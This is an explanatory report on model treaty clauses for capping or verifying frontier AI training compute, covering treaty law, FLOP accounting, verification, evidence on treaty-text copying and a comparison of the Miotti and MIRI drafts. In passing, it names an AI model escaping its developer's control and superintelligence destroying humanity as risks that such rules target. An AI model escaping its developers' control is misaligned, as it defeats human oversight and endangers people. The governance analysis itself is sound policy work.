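# Model treaty clauses for verifying or limiting frontier AI training

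## What a model clause is and what it would regulate

A model text is non-binding treaty language that an international organisation, a government or a group of outside experts publishes for states to use when they negotiate an agreement. States can change it or ignore it. A model clause is a single provision of such a text. The clauses in this report cover the training of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which a few companies build using very large numbers of specialised chips. Some clauses would ban training above a certain size, while others would only require states to report it or allow inspections.

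As of December 2026, no binding international agreement limits AI training. Governments have so far held talks and issued voluntary statements. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported one example, the US-China dialogue.

### From a draft to a binding treaty

Treaty negotiators need a draft to work from, and a delegation short of time or specialists can propose a model clause that has already been written. The delegations then negotiate the wording line by line and adopt the final text. DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, defines adoption as the formal act that establishes a treaty's form and content. Adoption does not oblige states to follow the treaty.

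Each state takes on treaty duties by its own consent. States usually sign first and ratify later, which leaves time for any approval their constitutions require. "Acceptance" and "approval" have the same legal effect as ratification, according to WIPO, the UN's intellectual-property agency. A state that never signed can join by accession, but only if the treaty provides for it or all the parties later agree, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civil nuclear programmes. If two rival powers start a treaty that they hope all other states will join, it would help to include an accession clause from the beginning.

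Even after a state ratifies a treaty, the treaty may not be in force. Its own provisions normally fix the date on which it enters into force, often some time after a set number of states have ratified, and it then binds only the states that consented (Samoa Ombudsman, *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions*, 2022). Drafters can set requirements so strict that the treaty never takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 lists 44 states that must all ratify, and it has never entered into force.

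A state can also join a treaty with a reservation, a statement that excludes or alters the effect of a provision for that state. Under the general rule, the treaty may ban reservations or permit only certain ones, and a reservation must not be incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose (WUNRN, *Terms for UN Member State Treaty Actions, as RESERVATIONS*, 2013, a repost of the United Nations' definitions). A reservation letting a state file its chip reports a month late would probably be compatible, but one exempting its military data centres from a training limit probably would not. Reservations have little role in bilateral treaties, where a "reservation" is in effect a new offer that the other side can refuse.

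Treaty clauses bind states, but companies do most of the training. Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* gives the example of the OPCW, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW has an interest in what AI models can do for chemists but no power to make an AI company hand over its evaluations. A clause on training therefore has to oblige each government to impose the limit on everyone in its jurisdiction, which requires domestic law.

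### Who writes model texts

International organisations draft some model texts. Their members negotiate the wording once, and then two states, or one state and the organisation itself, can adopt it with few changes. The OECD's model tax convention serves this purpose for tax treaties. A closer precedent for AI is the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol of 1997. Under an ordinary safeguards agreement, a state lets the IAEA check that nuclear material is not used in weapons. The protocol is a standard text that gives the agency's inspectors wider information and access than such an agreement does. It binds a state only once that state has concluded its own version with the agency.

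A government may instead write a model for its own negotiators. The United States has a model bilateral investment treaty, which its delegations use as an opening draft. Such a draft sets out what one side wants, and the other side reads it that way. How much of it survives negotiation depends a good deal on which side needs the agreement more.

Outside experts have no member states or delegation behind them, so their influence depends on their text and its reputation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers expect superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a draft of fifteen articles in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* condenses it. Another draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. No one has to make concessions to finish such drafts, so they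 can be complete and consistent in a way that negotiated texts rarely are, but they are poor evidence of what a government would sign.

Another weakness of the If Anyone Builds It draft, according to its annotations, is that its numbers are best guesses that would need more study. The annotations add that such details might well belong outside the treaty. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), for example, contains no detailed inspection procedures; each country settled those with the IAEA in a separate agreement. A model clause can be split in the same way, with its duty ("do not train above the limit") in the treaty and the figure in an annex or a technical agreement that the parties can change more easily. It therefore helps to know whether the duty or the figure is under discussion when judging a draft.

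(There is a further route by which non-binding words acquire force. The Samoa Ombudsman's infosheet notes that provisions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which its drafters did not intend to bind anyone, have since become binding as customary law. It is hard to imagine custom settling on a particular number of arithmetical operations. The same infosheet also explains that states often choose the title "declaration" precisely to avoid legal obligation. In arms control the word has a second use, for a party's formal statement of the items it holds, and a declaration in that sense can be a strict legal duty.)

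### What training is, and how to count it

A large language model consists of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, often hundreds of billions of them. In pre-training, the developer's software feeds the model a huge amount of text and has it predict each next fragment. After each batch of predictions, the software adjusts the weights to make the right answers slightly more likely. Over trillions of fragments, the model picks up grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning ability. Post-training then adapts the model for use. Developers train it on chosen examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

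Running a finished model, called inference, does not change its weights. Each answer to a user takes very little computation compared with a training run, but the total across millions of users can be large, and the same chips can do both jobs. Training can also include inference. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation can go into generating attempts that are then used to train the model. A clause that limits "training" has to make clear whether that computation counts. It also has to cover developers who use little computation to make an existing model much more capable, which is presumably one reason MIRI gives post-training its own, lower limit.

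Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into a model, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). The speed of a chip is a different quantity, FLOP per second or FLOP/s, and drafts that confuse them become meaningless. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, a processor that can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. MIRI puts it at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. The count itself is a multiplication:

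training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

If 10,000 H100s run for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 40% of their rated speed, they perform 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 40% is an assumption that allows for the time chips spend waiting for data from memory or from each other. A run of this size was frontier-scale in the recent past. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. A single H100 would need almost 2,500 years to do the same work, so developers use thousands at once. They have mostly put them in the same building or campus because the chips must constantly exchange results over very fast links.

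Chips and time are interchangeable in the formula, so 5,000 chips over 180 days produce the same total. A cap on the number of chips in one place therefore slows a developer down without limiting how much computation the training can eventually use. An observer who knows only the chips and the dates can calculate a ceiling by assuming the chips ran at 100% of capacity, which in the example gives about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the observer cannot tell from those figures whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

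A second way to calculate the total starts from the model. For the standard designs, pre-training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment of text, so a model with 400 billion parameters and 13 trillion fragments also needs about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer could misreport one of the two totals fairly easily, but it should be harder to make both match each other and the electricity bill.

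### Restriction, visibility and enforcement

A clause can restrict training, or it can make training visible to other states while leaving the developer free to proceed. MIRI's suggested path to a treaty includes an example of the second kind, a stage at which the United States and China would notify each other before major training runs but could not veto them. The US-China incident channel, as analysts described it in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, might do something similar for accidents.

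In practice, visibility clauses and limits overlap. Under MIRI's draft, training above a "monitored" threshold requires a report with the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. The run also needs approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, and the treaty's technical body can pause it, so the clause restricts training as well as making it visible. Even a bare duty to notify needs most of the same provisions as a ban: a definition of a training run, a threshold, and domestic rules that make companies tell their own government first. Visibility clauses are therefore a plausible place to start, but a wary state may be slow to accept them because a limit could later be added with few changes.

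*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. For example, inspectors might count the chips in a data centre and find 5,000 more than the state declared. Verification ends with that finding. Enforcement is what the other parties do in response, from demanding an explanation to imposing sanctions or worse. MIRI's draft accordingly puts chip-use checks, disputes and "protective actions" in different articles. If a treaty combines verification and enforcement so that inspectors' reports trigger automatic punishment, inspectors will meet much more resistance.

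A restriction can exist without verification. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. Such a promise may have some value as a signal, but it would be a weak basis for giving up a lead in AI.

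### Why rivals want verification first

Harack and colleagues compare the problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties fail to cooperate even though both would gain from it. Suppose two states each value training while the rival stops at 4, both stopping at 3, both training at 2, and stopping alone at 1. If neither can see what the other is doing, each does better by training, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival stops and 2 instead of 1 if the rival trains. Both therefore train and get 2, though both would have preferred 3. If each side can detect a breach early enough to resume its own training, a state that cheats gains a short lead and then gets the 2 of open competition, when it could have kept getting 3 by complying. This depends almost entirely on how early the breach is detected, because a method that takes seven months to detect cheating is worth very little if a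 six-month lead is decisive.

MIRI would dispute the ranking because it thinks superintelligence would be a disaster for the winner too. A government that believed this would not want to cheat, but it would still want verification, because its own restraint would achieve nothing if a rival that believed otherwise built superintelligence.

A state can learn some things without its rival's help, for instance from satellite images of data centres and power stations, but it cannot learn what computations the chips perform unless the rival cooperates. One side has to demonstrate compliance and the other has to examine the evidence. Harack and colleagues would base that cooperation on chips, because chips are physical objects and so easier to control than data or algorithms. But the openness needed to prove compliance may itself expose military and commercial secrets. They conclude that states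 could not verify rules on data-centre computation if they introduced them today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. This forecast comes from engineering and political analysis, and no pair of rival states has tried such verification. However, it rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites.

Working verification would not guarantee a deal either. The historical example cited is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which new ways of checking missiles helped make possible. But that treaty removed ground-launched missiles and left both sides their air- and sea-launched ones. It therefore fits a gloomier finding. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology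 that had no ready substitute. If frontier AI has no substitute, which is possible, verification is a condition of agreement, and the harder question is whether the states want an agreement.

How good the verification must be depends on what counts as success. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats success as a matter of degree and notes that even the Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the most effective agreements, has had violators. A training limit with gaps could still be worth signing, provided each side can estimate how large a training run the gaps might allow.

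## Do model texts shape later agreements?

A model text takes specialists months to write, and the work is worthwhile only if negotiators later use some of it. Researchers have strong evidence that treaty negotiators copy earlier texts, but weaker evidence that they copy model texts rather than treaties that states have already signed. This difference matters for limits on AI training because several model texts exist, but states have not yet signed a treaty that drafters could copy.

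Most of the evidence comes from trade, investment and tax treaties. States have signed thousands of these, enough for researchers to compare the texts by computer and measure what they share. Arms control treaties are much rarer and more varied, so the findings apply only partly to AI.

### How much negotiators copy

In a preferential trade agreement, states give each other better access to their markets than they give outsiders. Allee and Elsig (2015), in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, compared 211 bilateral agreements of this kind, all in English and signed between 1954 and 2009. Their software made 22,351 comparisons, checking each agreement against those that already existed and counting any run of five identical words as a match. The median agreement took 69% of its text from a single earlier one. The mean was lower, at 58%, because a minority of agreements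 had little in common with any other. Counting only whole matching sentences reduced the average overlap by about 10%. Some of the copying was careless. Canada's 2008 agreement with Peru contains annexes listing what Colombia would open to Canadian suppliers, because Canada was negotiating with both countries at the time.

Allee and Elsig later enlarged the sample to several hundred agreements. At least 100 of them took 80% or more of their text from one earlier treaty, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019). Governments with little negotiating capacity copied the most, along with powerful states that wanted to spread their own rules.

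In nearly all the pairs of treaties with the most overlap in the 2015 sample, one party was reusing its own earlier treaty. Few states publish models for trade agreements, as Peacock, Milewicz and Snidal point out in *Boilerplate in International Trade Agreements*, so most of this copying was from earlier treaties. A signed treaty can serve as a model even if nobody intended it to. If the United States and China signed even a modest agreement to notify each other of training runs, later drafters would probably start from it, even if the expert drafts were much better.

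Investment treaties, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors, come closer to the question because many governments do publish models for them. Alschner and Skougarevskiy (2016), in *Mappinginvestmenttreaties.com*, collected 1,628 of these treaties in English and split each into fragments of five characters. They then calculated the Jaccard distance between every pair:

distance = 1 − (fragments found in both texts ÷ fragments found in either text)

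Suppose two treaties each have 1,000 distinct fragments and share 800 of them. Together they have 1,200 distinct fragments, so the distance is 1 − 800/1,200, or 0.33, and the similarity is 67%. A program that reported the share of one treaty's text found in the other would put the same pair at about 80%, so percentages from studies that use different measures can't be compared directly.

British treaties were the most uniform, with an average similarity above 70% across more than 100 treaties and 35 years. Alschner and Skougarevskiy found blocks of similar texts when they sorted all the treaties by the richer party, but not when they sorted them by the poorer party. They concluded that rich states set the rules that poorer states accept. They had found much the same among 1,623 treaties in *Consistency and legal innovation in the BIT universe* (2015), and did again among more than 2,100 agreements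 in *Mapping the Universe of International Investment Agreements* (2016).

Their method also works on single clauses. The investment chapter of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which twelve states signed in 2016, overlaps by 81% with that of a 2006 US-Colombia agreement. Negotiators copied the clause on national treatment (treating foreign investors no worse than local ones) almost word for word. Investors had often invoked the clause on the minimum standard of treatment in claims against governments, and negotiators rewrote parts of it, presumably because those claims had shown them what the old wording could cost.

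Tax treaties offer the most direct test of whether models shape later agreements. They divide the right to tax cross-border income, and the OECD, the UN and the United States all publish models for them. *Who is Making International Tax Law?* (Ash and Marian, 2019) compared 4,052 tax treaties with 16 models, using counts of 45,259 technical words and phrases. For treaties signed in the two years before and after a new model came out, it divided each treaty's similarity to the new model by its similarity to the previous one. If negotiators were following the new model, this ratio should have jumped after publication. It did for the OECD models, but not for the UN or US models.

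However, the ratio was already rising before new OECD models appeared. The OECD's drafters were partly writing down what negotiators had begun to do, so some of their apparent influence reflects a change that was already under way. A model that is slightly ahead of existing practice seems to do better than one that tries to replace it.

The UN model, which leaves more taxing rights with the country where the income arises, looks more successful when its clauses are judged separately. *Tax Treaty Norms Among Lower-Income Countries and the Role of the UN* (Hearson, Heitmüller and Arel-Bundock, 2023) found that some of its provisions are already the norm in treaties that lower-income countries sign. *The Making of International Tax Law* (Ash and Marian, 2019), a preliminary draft of the full tax study, also suggests that UN policies have a delayed but lasting effect. A model can therefore fail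 as a whole even though countries adopt several of its clauses. This is encouraging for anyone drafting AI treaty articles that no government would accept in full.

Text comparison has two serious weaknesses as a measure of reuse. Because it counts words, it misses clauses that negotiators reworded, and it can miss small changes that matter enormously. If a treaty copied a model's training limit but changed the figure from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, the software would score the clauses as nearly identical even though the treaty allowed training runs a hundred times larger. The samples also contain only treaties that states signed. Models that led to no treaty are missing from the figures, which therefore make drafting a model look more likely to succeed than it is.

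### Why they copy

There is little support for some scholars' view that states follow standard tax terms because international custom obliges them to. Braumann, in *Taxes and Custom*, finds no evidence that states feel such a duty and thinks it more likely that they use uniform terms because it suits them. Ash and Marian's draft also counts against the view, since it finds that treaties did not move closer to the OECD model when the parties joined the OECD. Wide copying of a model clause on AI training would not by itself make the clause binding.

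A state's bargaining power explains more about whether its model terms are adopted than the terms themselves do. In 1991 Lawrence Eagleburger of the US State Department told the Senate that a new investment treaty with the Congo did not differ from the American model. A state with less bargaining power can have trouble keeping its standard terms, as Peacock and colleagues show with Britain after Brexit. When Britain sought its own trade deals, prospective partners pressed it to drop the standard human rights terms that the EU includes in its agreements. The terms had not changed, but Britain alone had less to offer than the EU.

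Copying also saves a government the work of drafting, and a clause that fits its existing law spares it new legislation. Peacock and colleagues tried to separate this motive from power, using 348 trade agreements from 1989 to 2009, of which 135 had clauses on labour rights and 107 on the environment. They scored the similarity of each pair of clauses from 0 to 1, based on shared five-word sequences, and treated a score of 0.5 or more as a link. Two American labour clauses that differ only in small ways, such as "Each Party" in one and "The Parties" in the other, score 0.65.

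Peacock and colleagues then modelled how the network of links grew. If negotiators copy to save effort, popular clauses should attract more copies, and a state should carry its own clause from one agreement to the next. If power matters most, negotiators should be especially likely to repeat rich states' language. The study concluded that negotiators copied mainly for efficiency and that power had no systematic effect. But the researchers chose labour and environmental clauses partly because the wording is vague and the subject peripheral to trade. A powerful state would have far more reason to fight over a limit on its largest AI companies than over a promise to "strive to ensure" something.

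Some governments save effort by barely examining the treaties they sign. The political scientist Lauge Poulsen argued in *Bounded Rationality and the Diffusion of Modern Investment Treaties* (2014) that officials in developing countries often overestimated the benefits of investment treaties and overlooked the risks. Standard terms let foreign investors sue the government before international arbitrators, and many officials took this seriously only after an investor brought a claim against their own country. Diplomats could conclude such treaties quickly. Cameroon, for example, signed almost identical ones with Guinea, Mali and Mauritania on a single day in May 2001, during a UN conference. Deference to experts may have a similar effect in tax. Hearson argues in *Bargaining away the tax base* that financial self-interest alone cannot explain why developing countries sign tax treaties, and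 that their officials looked to the OECD for expertise.

A model can also help when both sides scrutinize every clause and distrust each other. Each may refuse to work from the other's draft, because accepting it would look like a concession, but agree to start from a text that neither wrote. Allee and Elsig note that standard language can serve as this kind of focal point when the parties to a contract disagree. A model could plausibly do the same in talks between the United States and China if both regard its authors as neutral, though Beijing might not see an American non-profit that way.

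Finally, a standard clause can come with an agreed explanation. The OECD publishes a commentary on each article of its tax model, and tax officials and courts use it to interpret treaties that contain the same words. Negotiators who reword an article make its interpretation less certain. Alschner and Skougarevskiy observe that treaty drafters rarely vary established wording for style, because readers will assume that a different phrase means something different. The annotations to the existing AI drafts explain what the drafters wanted, but no group of governments has endorsed them, so they would carry much less weight in a dispute.

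### Would strong states have got the same terms anyway?

A sceptic could accept all these figures and still doubt that models matter. Perhaps strong states get the terms they want, and the model is simply where they wrote them down. If so, a draft by outsiders would not affect later agreements.

Israel's investment treaties suggest that countries sometimes adopt a model text without being pressed to. Israel's 1991 treaty with Hungary overlaps by 73% with one that Britain had signed with the Congo two years earlier. Britain was not a party to the Israeli treaty, so it could not have insisted on the terms. Alschner and Skougarevskiy infer that Israel used the British template to design its own programme. Bargaining power also doesn't seem to explain Mauritius's treaties with India, Ghana and Egypt, which look more like its own other treaties than like those of its larger partners. Alschner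 and Skougarevskiy attribute this to technical expertise and a consistent policy, though Mauritius still accepted the other side's terms when it negotiated with developed countries.

Poulsen's argument also weakens the objection. If officials did not notice what the arbitration clause could do, the proposing state did not win it by hard bargaining. Governments accepted the clause because it was standard, and they might well have asked for something narrower if they had been made to consider it line by line.

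The tax results are harder to interpret. The jump after each new OECD model suggests that publication itself had an effect, but the model also reflects what powerful governments prefer, because the OECD's members include most of the world's rich states. The lack of a jump after new US models does not show that power is unimportant, because the United States wrote them for its own treaties, which are a small part of the 4,052.

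Nobody can rerun a negotiation without the model text, so we can't be sure how much influence it had. Model texts probably do little to shape the central bargain, such as whether a state accepts a limit on training at all. They seem to have more influence on much of the remaining text, which negotiators often take from whatever drafts are available. Those provisions can matter a great deal in an AI agreement, where the definition of a training run might determine whether a limit has any effect.

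The United States and China have plenty of lawyers and would examine every word of a treaty between them, though a model could save them time and show them options. Smaller states that later join an agreement or sign parallel ones are more likely to copy terms without scrutiny. Anyone drafting a model with those states in mind should be careful about what the standard terms commit them to.

### Two sets of nuclear models

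The IAEA's model texts are among the most successful. More than 180 states have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, and nearly all of these agreements follow a standard text that the agency's members negotiated in the early 1970s. About 140 states have an additional protocol based on the 1997 model, although some altered the text.

Several of the explanations above apply here. The NPT obliges its non-nuclear-weapon parties to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and the agency had a text ready. The Model Additional Protocol is better evidence that a model text itself influences states, because the NPT does not require them to conclude an additional protocol. The IAEA is also a party to every agreement and has good reason to want its inspectors to work under the same rules everywhere. This resembles what Allee and Elsig found in trade, where copying was heaviest when one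 party used its own text with successive partners. If an AI treaty created an agency that made a separate inspection agreement with each state, the first agreement would probably set the wording for most of the others.

The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention had no such institution behind it. Networks of lawyers, scientists, engineers and physicians drafted it in 1997, borrowing heavily from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and revised it in 2007. It would have banned nuclear weapons and required states to declare their warheads, nuclear material and facilities, and to destroy their weapons in five phases. A new agency would have checked the declarations through a monitoring network and inspections, including challenge inspections. The convention would also have protected individuals who reported breaches. The UN circulated the original at Costa Rica's request, and Costa Rica and Malaysia later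 put forward the revised version. In 2008 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, recommended it as a good starting point for negotiations.

Yet the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017, contains very little of that system. A state that joins while it still has nuclear weapons must destroy them under a plan with deadlines, and an international authority must verify the destruction. The treaty leaves the parties to choose that authority later and does not set out its inspection procedures.

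The main reason was that none of the nuclear-armed states attended the negotiations. Detailed rules for dismantling warheads depend on the design of the weapons, the layout of the plants and how much access the owners will tolerate, and the governments taking part could not settle these matters for the owners. Many of these governments had also changed strategy. A full convention needed the nuclear-armed states from the beginning, but other states could adopt a short prohibition without them and hope it would make the weapons less acceptable. The UN General Assembly's mandate reflected this strategy by asking for a treaty to prohibit nuclear weapons, "leading towards their total elimination". The conference had only about four weeks of meetings to write it.

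So the delegates left out the experts' more ambitious verification system because they were writing a different kind of treaty, for different parties, not because they had examined the system and found it technically wrong. They still needed a way to check that civilian nuclear material stayed civilian in the states that did take part, and for this they used a model text. The 2017 treaty requires parties without a comprehensive safeguards agreement to conclude one, and cites the IAEA's standard text by its document number.

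It is harder to say whether the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention influenced the 2017 treaty's prohibitions. Both texts ban developing, producing, stockpiling and using the weapons. But each party to the treaty "undertakes never under any circumstances" to do these things, and the same phrase opens the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, so the delegates could have taken it from there. Someone comparing the texts would find the similarity and could easily attribute it to the wrong source.

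MIRI's AI treaty draft is in a similar position to the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention in 1997, since its verification depends on the United States and China, which have not agreed to it. If countries without large AI developers adopted a ban on dangerous training first, they would probably keep the draft's prohibition and postpone the inspection of American and Chinese data centres. Drafters who expect this could write a prohibition that works alone and put the verification provisions in a protocol that other states could accept later.

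### What AI bills in the United States add

Legislators have already begun to reuse one another's AI provisions. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was circulating a draft federal bill in Congress that would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and accept regular reviews by outside evaluators. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft that uses language from California's recent AI laws.

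The clearest example is Anthropic's draft AI bill, which uses the same figures as SB 53, a California law of 2025: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes the similarity. In SB 53, the figures help define the catastrophic risks that large developers must assess and plan for. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only after showing a federal judge that it posed an imminent risk of harm on that scale through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. A reader who checked only whether the figures were reused would miss this change from a duty on companies to a restriction on the government.

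Other provisions have spread between states and then to Congress. Illinois passed a bill that responded to similar transparency laws in California and New York and added independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 then expanded on the audit requirement. California has since enacted two laws on audits and independent safety assessments, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The registered evaluators in Anthropic's draft are a similar idea, but a shared idea is weaker evidence of copying than shared wording or an unusual figure. No one has yet published a text comparison of these bills like those for trade treaties.

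This is weak evidence of whether rival states would copy from one another. American legislators share a legal system and regulate many of the same companies, which save money if a federal law uses terms they already follow. Congress can also copy a state's clause into federal law and override the original, whereas neither the United States nor China could override the other's law. The House draft would block certain state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

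The bills do suggest that treaty language might come from domestic law. A government that has defined a frontier model in statute will probably prefer a treaty that uses the same definition, because it can then comply without new legislation. If American and Chinese law used different measures, each delegation would favor its own, and a model clause for converting between them would be more useful than one that introduced a third.

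### A test for a model clause

The evidence suggests six questions to ask about a clause. Nobody has tested whether the answers, taken together, predict reuse, and how much weight to give each question is a matter of judgement.

1. Have states or legislatures already used it? Negotiators copy signed treaties heavily, and the IAEA's standard text was in use around the world when the 2017 nuclear treaty cited it. A clause adapted from an existing agreement has an advantage over a new one.

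2. Can it move to other parties with few changes? In Ash and Marian's draft, rules on pricing between related companies and procedures for settling disputes between tax authorities grew much more alike over time. Provisions on which taxes and territories a treaty covers did not, presumably because they depend on the countries. In an AI agreement, the method for counting FLOP can be general, while the list of data centres belongs in an annex.

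3. Does it avoid deciding who gains most? Peacock and colleagues found copying for efficiency in clauses with low stakes. The figure in a training limit could favour whichever state is ahead, so negotiators will probably bargain over it afresh even if they copy the sentence around it.

4. Will it work with the states that are likely to join? The verification system of the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention depended on governments that stayed away. A clause that needs every leading AI state is more fragile than one that two states, or a group of smaller ones, could operate.

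5. Does it fit the law and practice that the parties already have? A reporting duty that matches domestic rules costs a government little. One that requires a new licensing system may need a legislature's approval.

6. Is there an institution to maintain and explain it? The OECD updates its tax model and publishes commentary, and the IAEA uses its own models in dealing with one state after another. An expert group can publish a good clause, but it may not have the staff or standing to keep it current for twenty years.

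A definition of training compute does well on most of these questions, while a clause that lets a new international agency halt a training run does badly on nearly all of them, even though an agreement might be useless without it. The test estimates how much of a clause will survive negotiation. Drafters should work hardest on provisions that are necessary but unlikely to survive without that effort.

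## Choosing what to limit and where to set the threshold

The published drafts for a limit on AI training all restrict the computation used to train a model, but they set different limits. The strictest would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, while the most permissive would allow up to 10²⁷, a thousand times more. The drafts also give different people the power to change the limit. Who holds that power may matter as much as the limit itself, because developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount of computation.

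### The published drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) combines some principles from another 2023 draft, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, with others from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any state could join. Each party would have to prohibit the development, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP, and regulate systems above a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP.

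This draft does not create an inspectorate. Governments would report large concentrations of chips themselves, practise halting a dangerous training run, and negotiate in good faith to create an agency later. The 2017 nuclear weapons treaty has much the same arrangement.

Miotti's definition of artificial intelligence reuses existing definitions. Five of its six alternative parts match the definition in the US defence authorisation act for 2019 almost word for word, and the sixth matches an OECD definition. A government would have little basis for objecting that the wording is unfamiliar, but the overlap between the six parts would leave plenty of room for legal disputes.

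MIRI published two drafts in 2025. The first, the If Anyone Builds It draft, would create an International Superintelligence Agency modeled on the OPCW. Each party would have one vote in a conference, and a council of 15, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, would supervise a technical secretariat. The second, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), is the fifteen-article draft described earlier. It keeps the training limits but replaces the first draft's structure, and its council initially has only two members, the United States and China.

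| | Miotti | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Treaty | Treaty | "Agreement" |
| Intended parties | All states | All states | The US and China first, then as many others as possible |
| Governing body | None until the parties negotiate one | New agency; council usually decides by majority | Two-member council; each member has a veto |
| Training between the lower and upper thresholds | Each state regulates its own developers | Developer's state reports it; 30 days' silence from the agency counts as approval | US and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it in writing |
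| Who can change the thresholds | Yearly conference, later the agency | Agency head for 30 days, then a council majority | Head of the technical body for 30 days, then both council members |

Most other proposals are less complete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals that describe verification or enforcement in detail. Only four set a threshold, and the rest focus on how to check compliance with whatever threshold states choose.

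### Why MIRI gave verification to the United States and China

The earlier MIRI text already conceded in its annotations that a central agency needs a great deal of trust. Governments might refuse to give an international body so much authority, or might suspect that its most powerful members controlled it. The annotations sketched an alternative in which the United States and China would start with a narrow arrangement between themselves and bring in other states later. Each of the two would give up less autonomy this way. The November revision largely adopts this alternative.

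Scher and colleagues believe that the United States and China would each insist on reaching its own conclusions from its own intelligence. Their technical body therefore coordinates the work and passes everything it learns to both governments, unfiltered. The agency in the earlier draft would have kept the details of declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. The newer approach has some precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union verified the INF and START treaties without an agency in between.

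The change makes the text easier for the two leading AI powers to accept and harder for everyone else. Under the revision, amendments take effect once the council agrees, and other parties can only recommend them. A country such as India or France would therefore be accepting limits that two foreign governments could change without its consent. Scher and colleagues allow for more council members, and they acknowledge that powerful states will join only if the agreement serves their interests.

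The approval rule would also be hard to administer, because inspectors from both countries would have to sign off on every training run above 10²² FLOP anywhere in the coalition. A large data centre can do that much computation in under an hour, so there would probably be a great many such runs. Either government could, for example, delay a Japanese university's medical model for reasons unrelated to safety. The technical body could exempt whole classes of activity, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and would probably have to use this power heavily. The earlier draft's rule, under which silence counts as consent, would be much easier to administer, though it relies on the agency reading the notices it receives.

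### Why limit computation?

Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what models can do, but they chose to limit training computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer can estimate the FLOP in advance, and an inspector can check the estimate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for choosing computation: large training runs need physical infrastructure that others can detect, states can deny one another advanced chips, and operations can be counted.

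A numerical limit also prevents some arguments about wording. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, so the parties argued about measurements rather than about what counted as a "large" explosion. A limit can also be lower than what states already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships to meet its limits.

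A nuclear weapon's yield is closely related to the damage it can do, but training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and the relationship changes every year. The researcher Sara Hooker, whom Ansari cites, argues that fixed thresholds are likely to fail for this reason. Some models far below the thresholds can also be dangerous, and lowering the limit enough to cover them would disrupt a lot of ordinary academic and commercial work.

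These objections are serious, but a treaty would still need a boundary that the parties can observe, and the drafts show how hard it is to write one without a number. MIRI defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no inspector can safely test for that. Scher and colleagues get round this with a legal presumption that any developer who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, whatever purpose it claims. Their agreement therefore relies mostly on the FLOP figure. Miotti adds a separate ban on human-level AI but gives no test for it, and parties could argue for years about whether a model had reached that level.

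### The figures in the drafts and in current law

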